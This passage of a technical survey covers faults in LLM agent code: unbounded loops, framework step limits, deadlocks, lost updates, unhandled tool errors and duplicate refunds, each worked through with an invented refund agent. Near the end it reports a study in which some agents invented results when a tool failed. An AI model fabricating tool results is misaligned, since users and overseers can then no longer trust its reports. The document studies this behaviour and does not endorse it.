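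LangGraph, the framework, limits the number of steps in a run, but that limit may not stop this loop. NVIDIA's code has the form of a LangGraph step. If it does run as one, the whole loop takes place inside that step, and the step count doesn't rise while the loop is running.

### A limit on the wrong loop

Suppose the refund agent's developer replaces the `decide` step with a small agent that can also read the customer's earlier orders, and limits this inner agent to ten turns. This doesn't limit the number of rounds of the outer loop, because each "look again" restarts the inner agent with another ten turns. Over n rounds of the outer loop, the total number of model calls is at most 10 × n.

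Frameworks commonly reset their limits between calls or runs. In Strands Agents, another agent library, each limit applies to a single call, and the counters restart when a developer reuses the agent, according to its *strands.types.agent* reference. AutoGen's stopping conditions also reset after each run. To catch loops that mistakenly rely on such limits, IAL-Scan rejects a limit on an inner call unless it also controls the outer loop.

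If each turn costs one cent (an invented price) and the outer graph counts the inner agent as one step, a single customer's message could cost the shop this much:

| Limit on the outer loop | Rounds | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in the router, set to 3 | 3 | 30 | $0.30 |
| 25 steps | about 12 | about 120 | about $1.20 |
| 10,007 steps | about 5,000 | about 50,000 | about $500 |
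| None | no maximum | no maximum | no maximum |

The table assumes that every call costs the same. If the code keeps adding to the conversation, as bisheng's does, later calls cost more. If each round makes one call and adds as much text as the first call contained, twelve rounds cost as much as 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 first calls, and doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the cost. Eventually the conversation no longer fits in the model's context window, which may be what stops the run.

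### What the study found

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python projects with at least one star on GitHub, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The static analysis found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model narrowed these to 74. Two researchers independently read the code for each of the 74 and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects examined. Their reading established that these loops could run indefinitely, but not how many ever have.

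| Pattern | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Chats between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow loops without an effective bound | 9 |
| Messages that set the agent going again | 7 |
| Feedback through agent runs, delegation or an evaluator | 5 |

The researchers list a missing exit among the causes of 23 of the 68 faults. The loops in the other 45 presumably have some kind of exit, so a check for a reachable exit would have missed them. The researchers judge that 65 of the faults could run up large model bills and keep the model service busy, and that 19 could fill the context window.

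The reported precision is 68/74, or 91.9%, but it depends heavily on the language model. The static analysis alone was right in 68 of 340 cases, or 20%, so a developer would have to read five warnings on average to find one fault. The 20% may be slightly too low, since it counts all 266 candidates that the language model discarded as false alarms, and the researchers don't report checking them by hand.

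Some of the discarded candidates may well be real faults, because the language model is inconsistent. When the researchers ran the whole process three times, the static analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the final warnings included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults. Changing the model made a bigger difference. IAL-Scan gave 136 warnings with GPT-5.4 mini, of which 41 were confirmed faults, and 78 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, of which 54 were confirmed.

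In an ablation, the researchers removed one component of IAL-Scan at a time. The static test for bounds is the tool's central idea, but removing it made surprisingly little difference. The number of candidates rose only from 340 to 365, and the final warnings still included 60 of the faults, down from 68. One of the repeat runs of the complete tool also found 60, so the drop could be chance. The language model seems to recognize most limits without the test. The descriptions of the frameworks matter much more than the test does. Without them, IAL-Scan gave 276 warnings, and only 61 were right.

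The researchers also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the same task with the same model. It found 50 of the 68 faults but gave 140 warnings, used about 34 times as many tokens, and ran out of time or failed in 75 of the 264 projects. A simpler method, which sent files to the model one at a time, found 23 faults. These comparisons favor IAL-Scan because they used only projects where it had already produced a candidate and counted only faults it had found. Codex also had only three minutes per project. Still, the results suggest that a static search, which takes little compute, is a good way to choose which code a language model should read.

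The two alternatives also raised warnings at 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported. On review, seven of these were real faults, mainly LangGraph cycles, handwritten loops, and conversations between agents without an effective limit. IAL-Scan's recall on these projects is therefore at most 68/75, or 91%. There is no recall estimate for the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan produced no candidates and the researchers didn't try the alternatives.

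All six of IAL-Scan's false alarms were real loops with an effective bound that it had missed, such as a counter outside the loop body or a combination of a retry budget and timeouts. It also has trouble with custom schedulers and with stopping rules that depend on an outside system. But it can analyze an ordinary `while` loop, so it can check single-loop agents, where the graph checks find almost nothing.

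### Which limits come with the framework

Many developers never set a limit, so the framework's default determines how much damage a runaway loop can do.

| Framework | Default limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, Python | 10,007 steps | The run ends with an error. |
| LangGraph, JavaScript | 25 steps | The run ends with an error. |
| OpenAI's agent library | 10 turns | The run ends with an error, unless the developer has supplied a final answer. |
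| AutoGen team chat | None | The chat continues until a condition set by the developer stops it. |
| Strands Agents | None | The loop ends before the next turn if the developer has set a limit. |

The figure of ten turns comes from Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the reference for OpenAI's library. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the limit but doesn't give its default.

LangGraph's default step limit is easy to get wrong. LangChain documents a default of 25 steps for the JavaScript version, and its Python reference page *recursion_limit* also gives 25, but the default in current Python versions is about 400 times higher. The limit set in the code may also differ from the one in force. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, the forum user rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked locally, but the same app stopped after 25 steps on LangChain's hosting service. An analyzer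 reading that code would have recorded 100. This error was on the safe side because the actual limit was lower, but if the actual limit were higher than the recorded one, the developer would have less protection than the analyzer reported.

LangGraph counts parallel steps as one, so a limit on steps also doesn't directly limit model calls. If a workflow runs each step in parallel for all 100 items in an order, a run of 25 steps could make up to 2,500 model calls.

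The defaults do stop many simple loops. The original refund agent makes one model call per round, so at a cent per call it would cost about 12 cents under the JavaScript default and $50 under the Python one. AutoGen has no default, which fits with its 22 confirmed faults in the study, the second most of any framework. LangGraph had 23, which is harder to explain, since it always has a default and IAL-Scan's rules treat a default as an effective bound. Some of those loops may be inside a single step, like NVIDIA's. The researchers don't report how many of the 23 the default would eventually stop.

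A turn limit can stop a run before the task is finished. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes reaching the limit and being unable to retrieve the results of work the agent had apparently completed. OpenAI's library now lets developers supply a function that returns a prepared answer at the limit. The refund agent could use this to tell the customer that an employee will take over, provided the code also passes the case to an employee. If the code instead catches the error and restarts the agent, it creates an outer loop that the turn limit doesn't cover.

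### Loops that get nowhere within their limit

An agent can stay within its limit and still waste every round. If the shop set its counter to 50 instead of 3 and the courier had lost the parcel, the agent would read the same blank record 50 times and then email the customer. IAL-Scan would accept this loop because the counter is an effective bound.

You can't tell from the code whether a round makes progress. If the courier updates its record after the third lookup, looking again was sensible, but if the record never changes, the other 49 lookups were pointless. Only the data differ between these cases, so IAL-Scan excludes loops whose lack of progress depends on the meaning of the data. A runtime monitor could catch this loop by comparing each record with the previous one.

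The developer could also put that comparison in the router, so that the agent looks again only if the record has changed. An analyzer could check whether the router has such a rule, but not whether the rule compares the right thing. For example, a record that includes the time of the lookup changes every round, even when the parcel is still lost.

An analyzer also cannot tell whether a limit is too high. LangChain's help page suggests raising the limit for complex graphs and uses 1,000 as its example, which could be reasonable for a research agent but far too high for one that issues refunds. An analyzer could, however, multiply the limit by the cost of a round and report the result. A developer who would overlook a limit of 10,007 steps might notice a warning that one email could cost $500.

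## Agents that block each other or overwrite each other's work

In a deadlock, each of several agents waits for something that only another of them can supply. No agent takes a turn, so a limit on turns can't end the run.

Suppose the shop adds a second agent for exchanges, and both agents lock a record before changing it, so that no other program can change it at the same time. The refund agent locks the customer's order and then the stock record, because the returned item goes back into stock. The exchange agent locks the stock record first, to reserve the replacement, and then the order. If a customer asks for a refund and an exchange in two separate emails, the agents can block each other:

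| Moment | Refund agent | Exchange agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locks the order | Locks the stock record |
| 2 | Requests the stock record and waits | Requests the order and waits |
| 3 | Still waiting | Still waiting |

Both models may have done everything right. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that a deadlock over resources needs four conditions at once:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one agent can hold a resource at a time.
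- **Hold and wait:** an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- **No preemption:** nothing can take a resource away from the agent holding it.
- **Circular wait:** the agents form a circle in which each waits for a resource that the next one holds.

The shop could remove the circular wait by having both agents lock the order first. Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes a system that removes the third condition instead. Its agents edit a wiki and lock each page when they first read it. If an agent needs a page locked by an agent whose task arrived later, the agent with the later task must release its locks and retry. Agents therefore wait only for agents whose tasks arrived earlier, so the waits can't form a circle.

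Agents also get stuck without deadlocking. At a dead end such as `draft_offer`, the run isn't waiting for anyone, and in an endless loop the agent keeps working. Two agents can also keep using their turns to let each other go first. A turn limit would end both kinds of repetition, but a deadlock needs a timeout or a way to break the circle of waiting agents. *SyncPlan* (2026) describes a coordinator for teams of agents. Its detector reports a deadlock only when agents wait for each other in a circle, and leaves timeouts and other stalls to the rest of the program.

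### Joins that wait for a branch the router never chose

A join is a step that combines parallel branches. In Pydantic's *Joins and Reducers*, part of the documentation for another agent library, a join waits for all parallel tasks to finish and then passes on the combined result.

Suppose the shop's router starts both a refund calculation and a fraud check for refunds above $500, but only the calculation for smaller ones. The payment step is a join that waits for both. A $40 refund then never goes out, because the payment step waits for a fraud check that nobody started. This isn't a deadlock in the classical sense, because the steps aren't waiting for each other in a circle.

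Chen and colleagues gave APSIS a rule for joins whose incoming branches can never all arrive. It would catch a payment step that waited for two mutually exclusive branches, but that step would get stuck in every run, so a single test would catch it too. As worded, the rule wouldn't cover the $40 refund, because both branches arrive when a refund is large.

### What an analyzer needs to find a circular wait

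To find the deadlock between the refund and exchange agents, an analyzer needs to know which resources each step locks, in what order, and when it releases them. The workflow graph shows only the sequence of steps. With the locking information, the analyzer can draw a second graph that has resources as nodes and an edge from A to B wherever a step requests B while holding A. The refund agent adds an edge from the order to the stock record, and the exchange agent adds one from the stock record to the order. The two edges form a cycle, so a deadlock is possible if the agents can run at the same time and work on the same order.

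APSIS can't express this check because its vocabulary has no fact for holding a lock. It can find circular waits visible in the edges, such as two steps that each need the other's output before they can start.

The code may not fix the order in which an agent takes locks. If the model chooses which records to open, an analyzer would have to assume that any lock can follow any other, and it would warn about nearly every pair of locks. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on controlling concurrent agents, notes that it is often impossible to know in advance what an agent will write, because the agent forms its plan as it runs.

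Deadlocks are much easier to detect at run time. *SyncPlan*'s detector keeps a graph with an edge from one agent to another only while the first is waiting for the second. Before it adds an edge from agent i to agent j, it checks whether a path already leads from j to i, because the new edge would then complete a cycle. This check takes very little computation, but it finds a deadlock only when it is about to happen.

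### How often agents deadlock

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measures blocking between agents with the dining philosophers, a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. A language model plays each philosopher, and on every turn it takes the left fork, takes the right fork, releases what it holds, or waits. If all five reason alike and take the left fork on the first turn, no fork is free and nobody can eat.

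| Player | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

The exact rates don't matter much, because each comes from 20 or 30 runs and the developers have since released newer models. A more interesting result is that random moves did better than every model when all players acted at once, though the gap to GPT-5.2 could be chance. Copies of one model can easily all make the same choice, which random players rarely do.

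The benchmark's definition of deadlock is broader than the classical one. It counts any moment when all the forks are taken and no philosopher has two, even if somebody could still release a fork on the next turn. It also counts runs that hit the 30-turn limit before everyone has eaten enough. Claude's 60% deadlock rate comes largely from these timeouts, in which the philosophers alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they couldn't get, and nobody released one.

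The researchers then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. A single round of messages before each move barely lowered the deadlock rate, to 87%, presumably because all the agents announced their plans at once and none could react. With three rounds there were no deadlocks in 20 runs, and with five there was one. Three rounds required four to five times as many model calls. Deadlock was also less common at a larger table, at 10% with ten philosophers. Giving the model a memory of past turns made no detectable difference.

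Changing the prompt takes almost no effort and worked just as well. A bare prompt that left out the goal led to deadlock in every run. Asking each philosopher to predict its neighbors' moves reduced the deadlock rate to 5%, and asking it to sometimes delay reduced the rate to zero. Telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left also resulted in no deadlocks. Under that rule, some neighbors reach for the same fork first, and the one who misses it waits without holding a fork. A circular wait can't form because it requires every philosopher to hold one.

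Hasan and BusiReddyGari's results are better read as showing that the code determines whether deadlock is possible, and the model affects how often it occurs. They conclude that deadlock is determined by the protocol, "not by the model's capability", but the rates under a single protocol ranged from 25% to 90%. A prompt can only change how often deadlock occurs, because a model may ignore it. No deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. If the program running the table refused every grab that broke the odd-even rule, a circular wait could never form under any model, including the random one. An analyzer that reads the code can therefore establish that a deadlock is possible, but not how often it will happen.

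### Languages in which deadlock can't be written

A developer can also avoid deadlock by using a language that rules it out. In choreographic programming, the developer writes one program for the whole group, and a compiler derives each participant's program from it. A single line describes both sending and receiving a message, so the developer can't write a receive without a matching send.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) applies this approach to language-model agents. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. In the paper's language, every branch and loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which way to go. The work inside a step, such as a model call or a human decision, is a black box.

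Their main example has the same problem as the shop's $40 refund. A planner decides whether a plan needs review, and an orchestrator needs the reviewer's critique only if there was a review. The orchestrator can't know whether to wait for a critique unless it is told what the planner decided. The compiler solves this by adding messages in which the agent that makes a decision tells every agent involved in either branch what it chose.

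The theorem states that any partial run of the derived programs can be extended to a complete one, so no run reaches a point from which it can't finish. Bollig and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and the theorem holds regardless of what the models write. It also covers workflows that a model writes while the system is running. In a small test, GPT-4.1 wrote an acceptable workflow for an arithmetic problem in all ten attempts. All ten workflows ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer.

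The guarantee also assumes that loops end, and a model call that never returns still blocks every agent that needs its result. It covers waiting for messages but not what happens inside the black boxes, so the refund and exchange agents could still deadlock if they locked database records inside their steps. It applies only to workflows written in this language, so it doesn't help existing agents.

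### Parallel steps that write the same field

Locks can cause deadlock, but without them agents can overwrite each other's work. *S-Bus* (2026) describes the typical case, called a lost update. Two agents read the same version of some data, each prepares a valid change, and the agent that saves last silently overwrites the other's change.

Parallel steps in a workflow can conflict when they write to the same field of shared state and that field has no merge rule. The refund agent has this fault, since `get_order` and `get_delivery` both write `order_status`. The result depends on the framework. According to LangChain's help page *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE*, LangGraph stops with an error when several steps write to such a field in the same round, because it can't determine which value to keep. The refund agent would therefore crash on its first refund request, so any test of a refund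 would reveal the fault.

Chen and colleagues found a version that is harder to catch in an example workflow from NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit. The workflow splits a batch of material among parallel `create_batch_summary` steps, and each writes its result to a field called `summaries`. The developers had declared the field as a plain list with no merge rule. With a small batch, there is only one summary step and everything works. With a larger one, two or more steps write in the same round and collide. APSIS flagged the field, and the maintainers added a merge rule. (The toolkit's ready-made parallel step, which NVIDIA documents separately, avoids the problem by appending the branches' outputs to each other.)

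Chen and colleagues write that in this collision, either one summary silently overwrites the other or the run aborts. LangChain's page supports only the abort. The bug report that Chen and colleagues cite for the same fault elsewhere is also titled after the error message. An aborted run is bad for the user, but much better than a report with half the summaries missing.

Silent loss does happen in LangGraph when the parallel branches have different lengths. Suppose the courier's records are in French, and the shop adds a `translate` step after `get_delivery`. Now `translate`, rather than `get_delivery`, writes `order_status`:

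| Round | Steps that run | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `classify` | The router starts both lookups. |
| 2 | `get_order`, `get_delivery` | `get_order` writes `order_status`. |
| 3 | `decide`, `translate` | `decide` sees only the shop's record. `translate` overwrites `order_status`. |
| 4 | `issue_refund`, `decide` | The first refund goes out. `decide` runs again and sees only the courier's record. |
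| 5 | `send_email`, `issue_refund` | A second refund goes out if the second decision was also to refund. |

There is no error because no two steps write to the field in the same round. The second refund has a related cause. The developer drew a separate edge from each branch into `decide`, and LangGraph runs `decide` each time a branch finishes unless the developer declares a join. APSIS found this mistake in two public projects, including the NeMo toolkit again.

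Separate fields are sometimes a better repair than a merge rule. LangChain's page suggests a rule that appends each new value to a list. In the refund agent, every "look again" would add two more entries, and the model would have to work out which were current. It would be simpler to keep the shop's record in one field and the courier's in another.

Faults in shared data make up about half of the 36 new bugs that APSIS found. APSIS caught 31% of the known bugs in this group using only structural rules, and 81% when it also had information such as the merge rules.

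### Testing APSIS's definition of concurrency

To warn about colliding writes, an analyzer has to work out which steps can run at the same time. Chen and colleagues print this definition:

concurrent(u, v) ⇐ u ≠ v, ¬reaches(u, v), ¬reaches(v, u)

In words, two different steps are concurrent if no path leads from either to the other. The refund agent shows two problems with this.

Suppose the shop has repaired the exchange branch, and `draft_offer` and `issue_refund` both write a field called `outcome`. APSIS's rule for colliding writes would give a false alarm. No path connects the two steps, so the definition counts them as concurrent, but the first router sends each message to either the exchange branch or the refund branch, so no run contains both steps.

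The definition also misses the agent's real fault, which is that `get_order` and `get_delivery` run in parallel and both write to `order_status`. The "look again" retry creates a path from `get_order` through `decide` to `get_delivery`, and another in the opposite direction. The two steps therefore don't count as concurrent under the definition, and the double write produces no warning. The warning would appear if the shop removed the retry.

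An analyzer could avoid both errors by starting from the places where a run splits. In the `route_decision` code from the previous section, the router returns a list of two names to start both lookups, but a single name to start the payment. The analyzer could detect this difference in the code, then follow the two lookup branches until they meet.

The APSIS program may be more accurate than its printed definition suggests. It wrongly flagged only about 6% of the repaired workflows in this group, although few of those may contain exclusive branches that write the same field. It also found the NeMo bug, where the parallel steps appear to be copies of a single step. The definition requires two different steps, so the program presumably records each copy separately.

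### Stale reads and shared objects

Data can also change after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) calls this "stale generation". One agent reads a value, another changes it while the first agent's model is still generating its answer, and the first agent then saves a result based on the old value. In Khan's hypothetical example, an agent books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to 21 June.

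A human checkpoint can lengthen the time between an agent's check and the action that relies on it from seconds to days. If a $4,000 refund for a lost parcel waits overnight for approval, the parcel may arrive in the meantime, so the code should check the delivery status again before paying.

APSIS has a rule for stale reads, but it concerns the order of steps. It flags workflows in which one step writes to a store and another reads from it, with no path from the write to the read. Taken literally, the rule would also flag a normal workflow that looks up an order and later marks it as refunded.

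Merge rules don't help with data outside the workflow's own state. In the forum thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?*, one developer accepts that merge rules handle conflicts inside the graph but keeps running into conflicts "just outside" it. A reply suggests letting an agent save a file only if it has read the file since the last edit.

Other faults occur when several steps or runs unintentionally share one object in the program's memory. Suppose the shop's program creates one object at startup to hold the current customer's details, and every run uses it. The agent works as long as customers write one at a time, but when two write at once, the second customer's address can replace the first's just before the email goes out. APSIS looks for steps that use the same changeable object. The bugs it found include a memory store shared by all of a service's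 customers, and a shared slot for the run's identifier that could cause a person's approval to resume the wrong run.

### Finding the same faults in recorded runs

Khan's tools look for these faults in logs, where the agents' program records what each operation read and wrote, and when. A detector then reports stale generation if another agent wrote a different value between an operation's read and its write. Khan's machine-checked proofs show that the detector reports exactly the cases that meet the definition.

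Across three small workflows, each recorded for 100 sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions. Khan designed the workflows to differ in this way, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in practice. In the workflow where it occurred in every session, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either wrote to it. Khan also reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application, using the project's own test.

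A log records which steps ran together, so mutually exclusive branches cause no false alarms and a retry loop doesn't hide a collision. But a log of the NeMo example with small batches would contain nothing unusual, while APSIS could find the missing merge rule without running the agents.

Khan also compared ways of preventing stale generation. Locking the data cost up to 2.3 times as much as running without protection, and an agent that runs for hours could block other agents for just as long. It was cheaper to check, before saving, whether any data the agent had read had changed, and to redo the work if so. In the most precise comparison, this increased one workflow's token use by about 8%.

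Redoing the work isn't always worthwhile, because some stale reads are harmless. Khan tested how often fresh data would have changed an agent's decision. The results ranged from never, for an agent whose output didn't depend on the other agent's work, to always, for an agent whose job was to assess that work.

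## Tool errors that no code handles

The refund agent asks a payment provider to send money, and sometimes the provider doesn't answer in time. The shop's developer wrote no code for that case. In general, one of four things happens when a tool fails:

| Response | The refund agent after a payment timeout | What an analyzer can see |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes. | The run ends and the customer gets no email. | The missing handler, if it knows the framework's defaults |
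| The code swallows the error. | The run continues as if the refund had gone out. | Often the faulty handler |
| The error text goes to the model. | The model decides whether to pay again, check or give up. | That the model decides, but not what it will decide |
| The code takes a defined recovery step. | The code passes the case to an employee, for example. | The step and the route to it |

The original refund agent crashes, which is easy to notice but can still do harm. A customer who hears nothing will write again, and the new run has no record of the payment request that the first run sent.

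When a tool that the model calls produces an error, the framework's settings determine what happens. According to LangChain's *ToolNode*, LangGraph by default sends the model a description of the mistake if the model supplied invalid arguments, but if the tool itself fails, the exception passes up through the program. Setting `handle_tool_errors=True` sends every error to the model instead.

GitLab's bug report *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis* describes how its agent platform logged a failed tool call as a success. A tool tried to create a merge request (a proposal to change a project's code), and the server refused permission. The tool caught the exception and returned the error message as ordinary text. The step that runs the tools searched this text for five known error phrases, found none and logged a success, so the workflow continued without a merge request. At least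 four other tools have the same fault. An analyzer could find it because the code contains both the handler that returns normally and the list of phrases that its message doesn't match, but it couldn't do so for a tool on somebody else's server.

Sending the error to the model is common enough that standards support it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting tools to agents, a tool can mark its result with `isError: true` so that the model reads the error and can respond. MCP's *Errors* distinguishes these errors from protocol errors, which the model never sees.

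A defined recovery step is the easiest response to check. IBM's workflow builder, according to its *error handling* documentation, lets a developer set a number of retries and choose whether the workflow then stops with a message or follows a named edge to another step. An analyzer can follow that edge like any other. It also needs to know the platform's default retry behavior, which applies when a developer leaves out the number of retries and may be wrong for a payment. *SHIELDA* (2025) proposes a more elaborate run-time version that classifies the exception, looks up a recovery pattern, tries a local repair such as a retry, and escalates to an outside controller if that fails.

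### How common these faults are

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 popular Python repositories and analyzed a random sample of 385 faults by hand. They sorted the faults into 34 types. Only 11 faults were in the tool call itself, such as passing an argument the tool doesn't support. Another 47 (12%) were failure handling and robustness faults, a category that includes suppressed exceptions, lost error signals and recovery code that doesn't work.

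The researchers also recorded the faults' symptoms and causes. Unhandled exceptions made up 45 of the 352 symptoms. The most common cause of these exceptions, in 19 of the 45 cases, was that an error lost its context as it passed through the program's layers. Across all faults, the most common causes were mismatched data formats (28%) and changes in the software that the agents depend on (22%).

One of the study's statistical rules suggests that roughly a third of faults in exception handling are quiet. Two thirds, or 18 cases, surfaced as unhandled exceptions, which implies that about nine showed up in some other way. The true share of quiet faults is probably higher, since people can only report a swallowed error after noticing its effects.

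Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications, so these figures don't show how often a developer like the shop's forgets to handle a timeout. In the same study, 145 practitioners rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average, with exception handling among the highest rated. About 84% considered the list broadly complete.

### Agentable, an early detector

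Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents*, built the first static analyzer aimed at this kind of fault. They started from 6,854 posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow, kept 331 with code and an accepted answer, and derived eight types of defect. Their tool, Agentable, then searched 84 open-source agents for them, and the researchers checked a sample of its warnings:

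| Defect | Warnings | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| A model unsuited to agent work | 76 | 40 of 43 |
| A missing or misleading tool description | 110 | 47 of 52 |
| No safeguard against model output that the code can't parse | 56 | 27 of 36 |
| A tool that returns nothing or has faulty code | 140 | 46 of 57 |
| A tool name or result that triggers the wrong action | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| No fault tolerance around a tool call | 21 | 16 of 17 |
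| A faulty call to the model's API | 139 | 49 of 57 |
| Packages shared by a tool and the agent, whose versions could conflict | 345 | 75 of 75 |

Agentable first converts the program into a code property graph, which combines its syntax, execution order and data flow. For the sixth defect, it locates the places where the agent runs a tool and extracts the surrounding code. It then uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether the tool's input and output have the necessary protection, such as a `try` and `except` block.

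The overall precision was 301/339, or 89%. That somewhat overstates Agentable's accuracy, because the last row contains warnings about possible conflicts, which the researchers acknowledge Agentable can't confirm. Without that row, precision is 226/264, or 86%. Agentable also found 71 of 78 defects that the researchers had planted in copies of one project. Only four of the planted defects concerned fault tolerance around tools. Agentable found all four, but a detector that misses a third of such faults would also find all four about one time in five.

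The sixth check also has a gap in principle. It looks for protection around the call, so it could easily accept the `try` and `except` block in GitLab's faulty tool, even though that block swallows the error.

Later analyzers mostly check for other faults. Agentproof's six graph checks don't cover tool errors, and IAL-Scan covers them only where a retry loop has no effective bound. Most newer research on tool errors involves running agents and making their tools fail on purpose.

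### A payment that may have gone through

A timeout at the payment provider doesn't reveal whether the customer got the money. The request may never have arrived, the provider may have paid and its reply got lost, or the payment may still be in progress. The number of refunds the customer receives depends on which of these happened and on what the agent does next:

| The agent's response | Request never arrived | Paid, reply lost | Still in progress |
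|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry immediately | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Look for the payment, retry if it isn't there | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Retry with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(This assumes that the provider treats each request as a new payment. Some refund operations are safe to repeat, because they reverse a particular charge and the provider will only do that once.)

Checking for the payment before retrying fails if the payment is still in progress, although OpenAI's *Functions* recommends this check for functions with side effects when the developer's code has no saved result. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this failure. Suppose the request times out at time t₀ and the provider's records lag by λ. To guarantee that the refund is paid within time T if the first request never arrived, the agent must send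 a second request by t₀ + T.

Now suppose the first request did arrive, but the provider doesn't execute it until t₀ + δ, where δ > T + λ. The agent can observe only the same things before it retries in both cases, so it sends the second request here too, and the customer receives two refunds. The proof doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

If the provider guarantees that no request can take longer than Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. Li tested this on simulated services. When payments and other actions went through 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84%.

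An idempotency key, a label that the agent's code sends with a request, avoids the wait. If a later request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the first result instead of paying again. In Li's tests, agents attached keys in 98% of runs when every tool accepted one, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. No retry that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from runs where the first attempt had no key. In two other runs, the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1`.

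### What a check can verify

Suppose the shop's developer repairs the payment step like this:

```python
def issue_refund(state):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            payments.refund(state["order_id"], state["amount"],
                            idempotency_key=str(uuid4()))
            break
        except Timeout:
            continue
    return {"refund_status": "paid"}
```

An analyzer that checked only for a handler, a retry limit and an idempotency key would find all three and accept the code. But `uuid4()` generates a new random key on every attempt, so the provider may pay the refund three times. If all three attempts time out, the step still records the refund as paid, and the agent emails the customer a confirmation.

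A better analyzer could find both faults without running anything. It would trace where the key comes from and find that the code creates it inside the loop. It would also follow the path where every attempt fails and find that it returns the same result as success. The developer should create the key once, before the loop, from the order number and a number that identifies the refund. The step should return "paid" only after a successful call and "unknown" otherwise, and a router should send unknown cases to an employee.

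How the code builds the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a block of time. If the shop's code recomputed such a key for each attempt, a retry in a new block would get a new key and no protection. An analyzer can check whether the code saves the key, but it has no code to trace if the model writes the key itself.

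Other conditions lie outside the shop's code. The provider might ignore the key, or delete it after a day, so an employee who resumes the run after the weekend could trigger a second payment. The provider's library might also return normally after a failed payment and record the failure in a field that the step never reads. An analyzer would then treat the call as successful. It could warn that the code doesn't use the returned value, but it would need the provider's documentation to determine whether that matters.

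### Whether a capable model makes the handler unnecessary

Giving the error to a good model may be better than writing a handler. Li's results support this for many errors. After a lost reply, the six strongest models checked what had happened before retrying, and caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for the two weaker models. When the request had never gone through, agents completed the task 99% of the time.

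Li also found that error-handling code can do harm. Many software libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout. Adding such retries beneath the agent reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the action before the model received the timeout error. An analyzer should therefore check which tools a retry policy covers, and warn if the policy covers a payment without a key.

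But the same six models caused duplicates in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress. The figure was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, a fault that gave the model no error to respond to. Li also instructed the models to make every action happen exactly once, and duplicates were more common without that instruction. Li caused these faults deliberately in simulated services, so the rates measure how often duplicates follow such a fault, not how often the fault occurs.

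Models are also more likely to miss a failure when the tool doesn't return an explicit error, according to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which ran 1,920 trials. Reasoning models noticed fewer failures than comparable models without reasoning, and recovered no better overall. Better models may not help much with a tool like GitLab's if the code hides the failure from them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), some agents invented results when a tool failed. They did this less when a second model checked their work against the tools' actual output.

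Even an explicit error message may not lead to the right action. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gave open models errors that called for a simple retry, and five of the six models retried in at most 37% of cases. In a separate benchmark, repeating the error in a new user message with a sentence of advice raised success on explicit errors by 10 to 14 percentage points. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, but wording can affect newer models too. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed three GPT-5.6 models a valid idempotency key and an invalid one. Two models always chose the valid key. The third chose it in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key".

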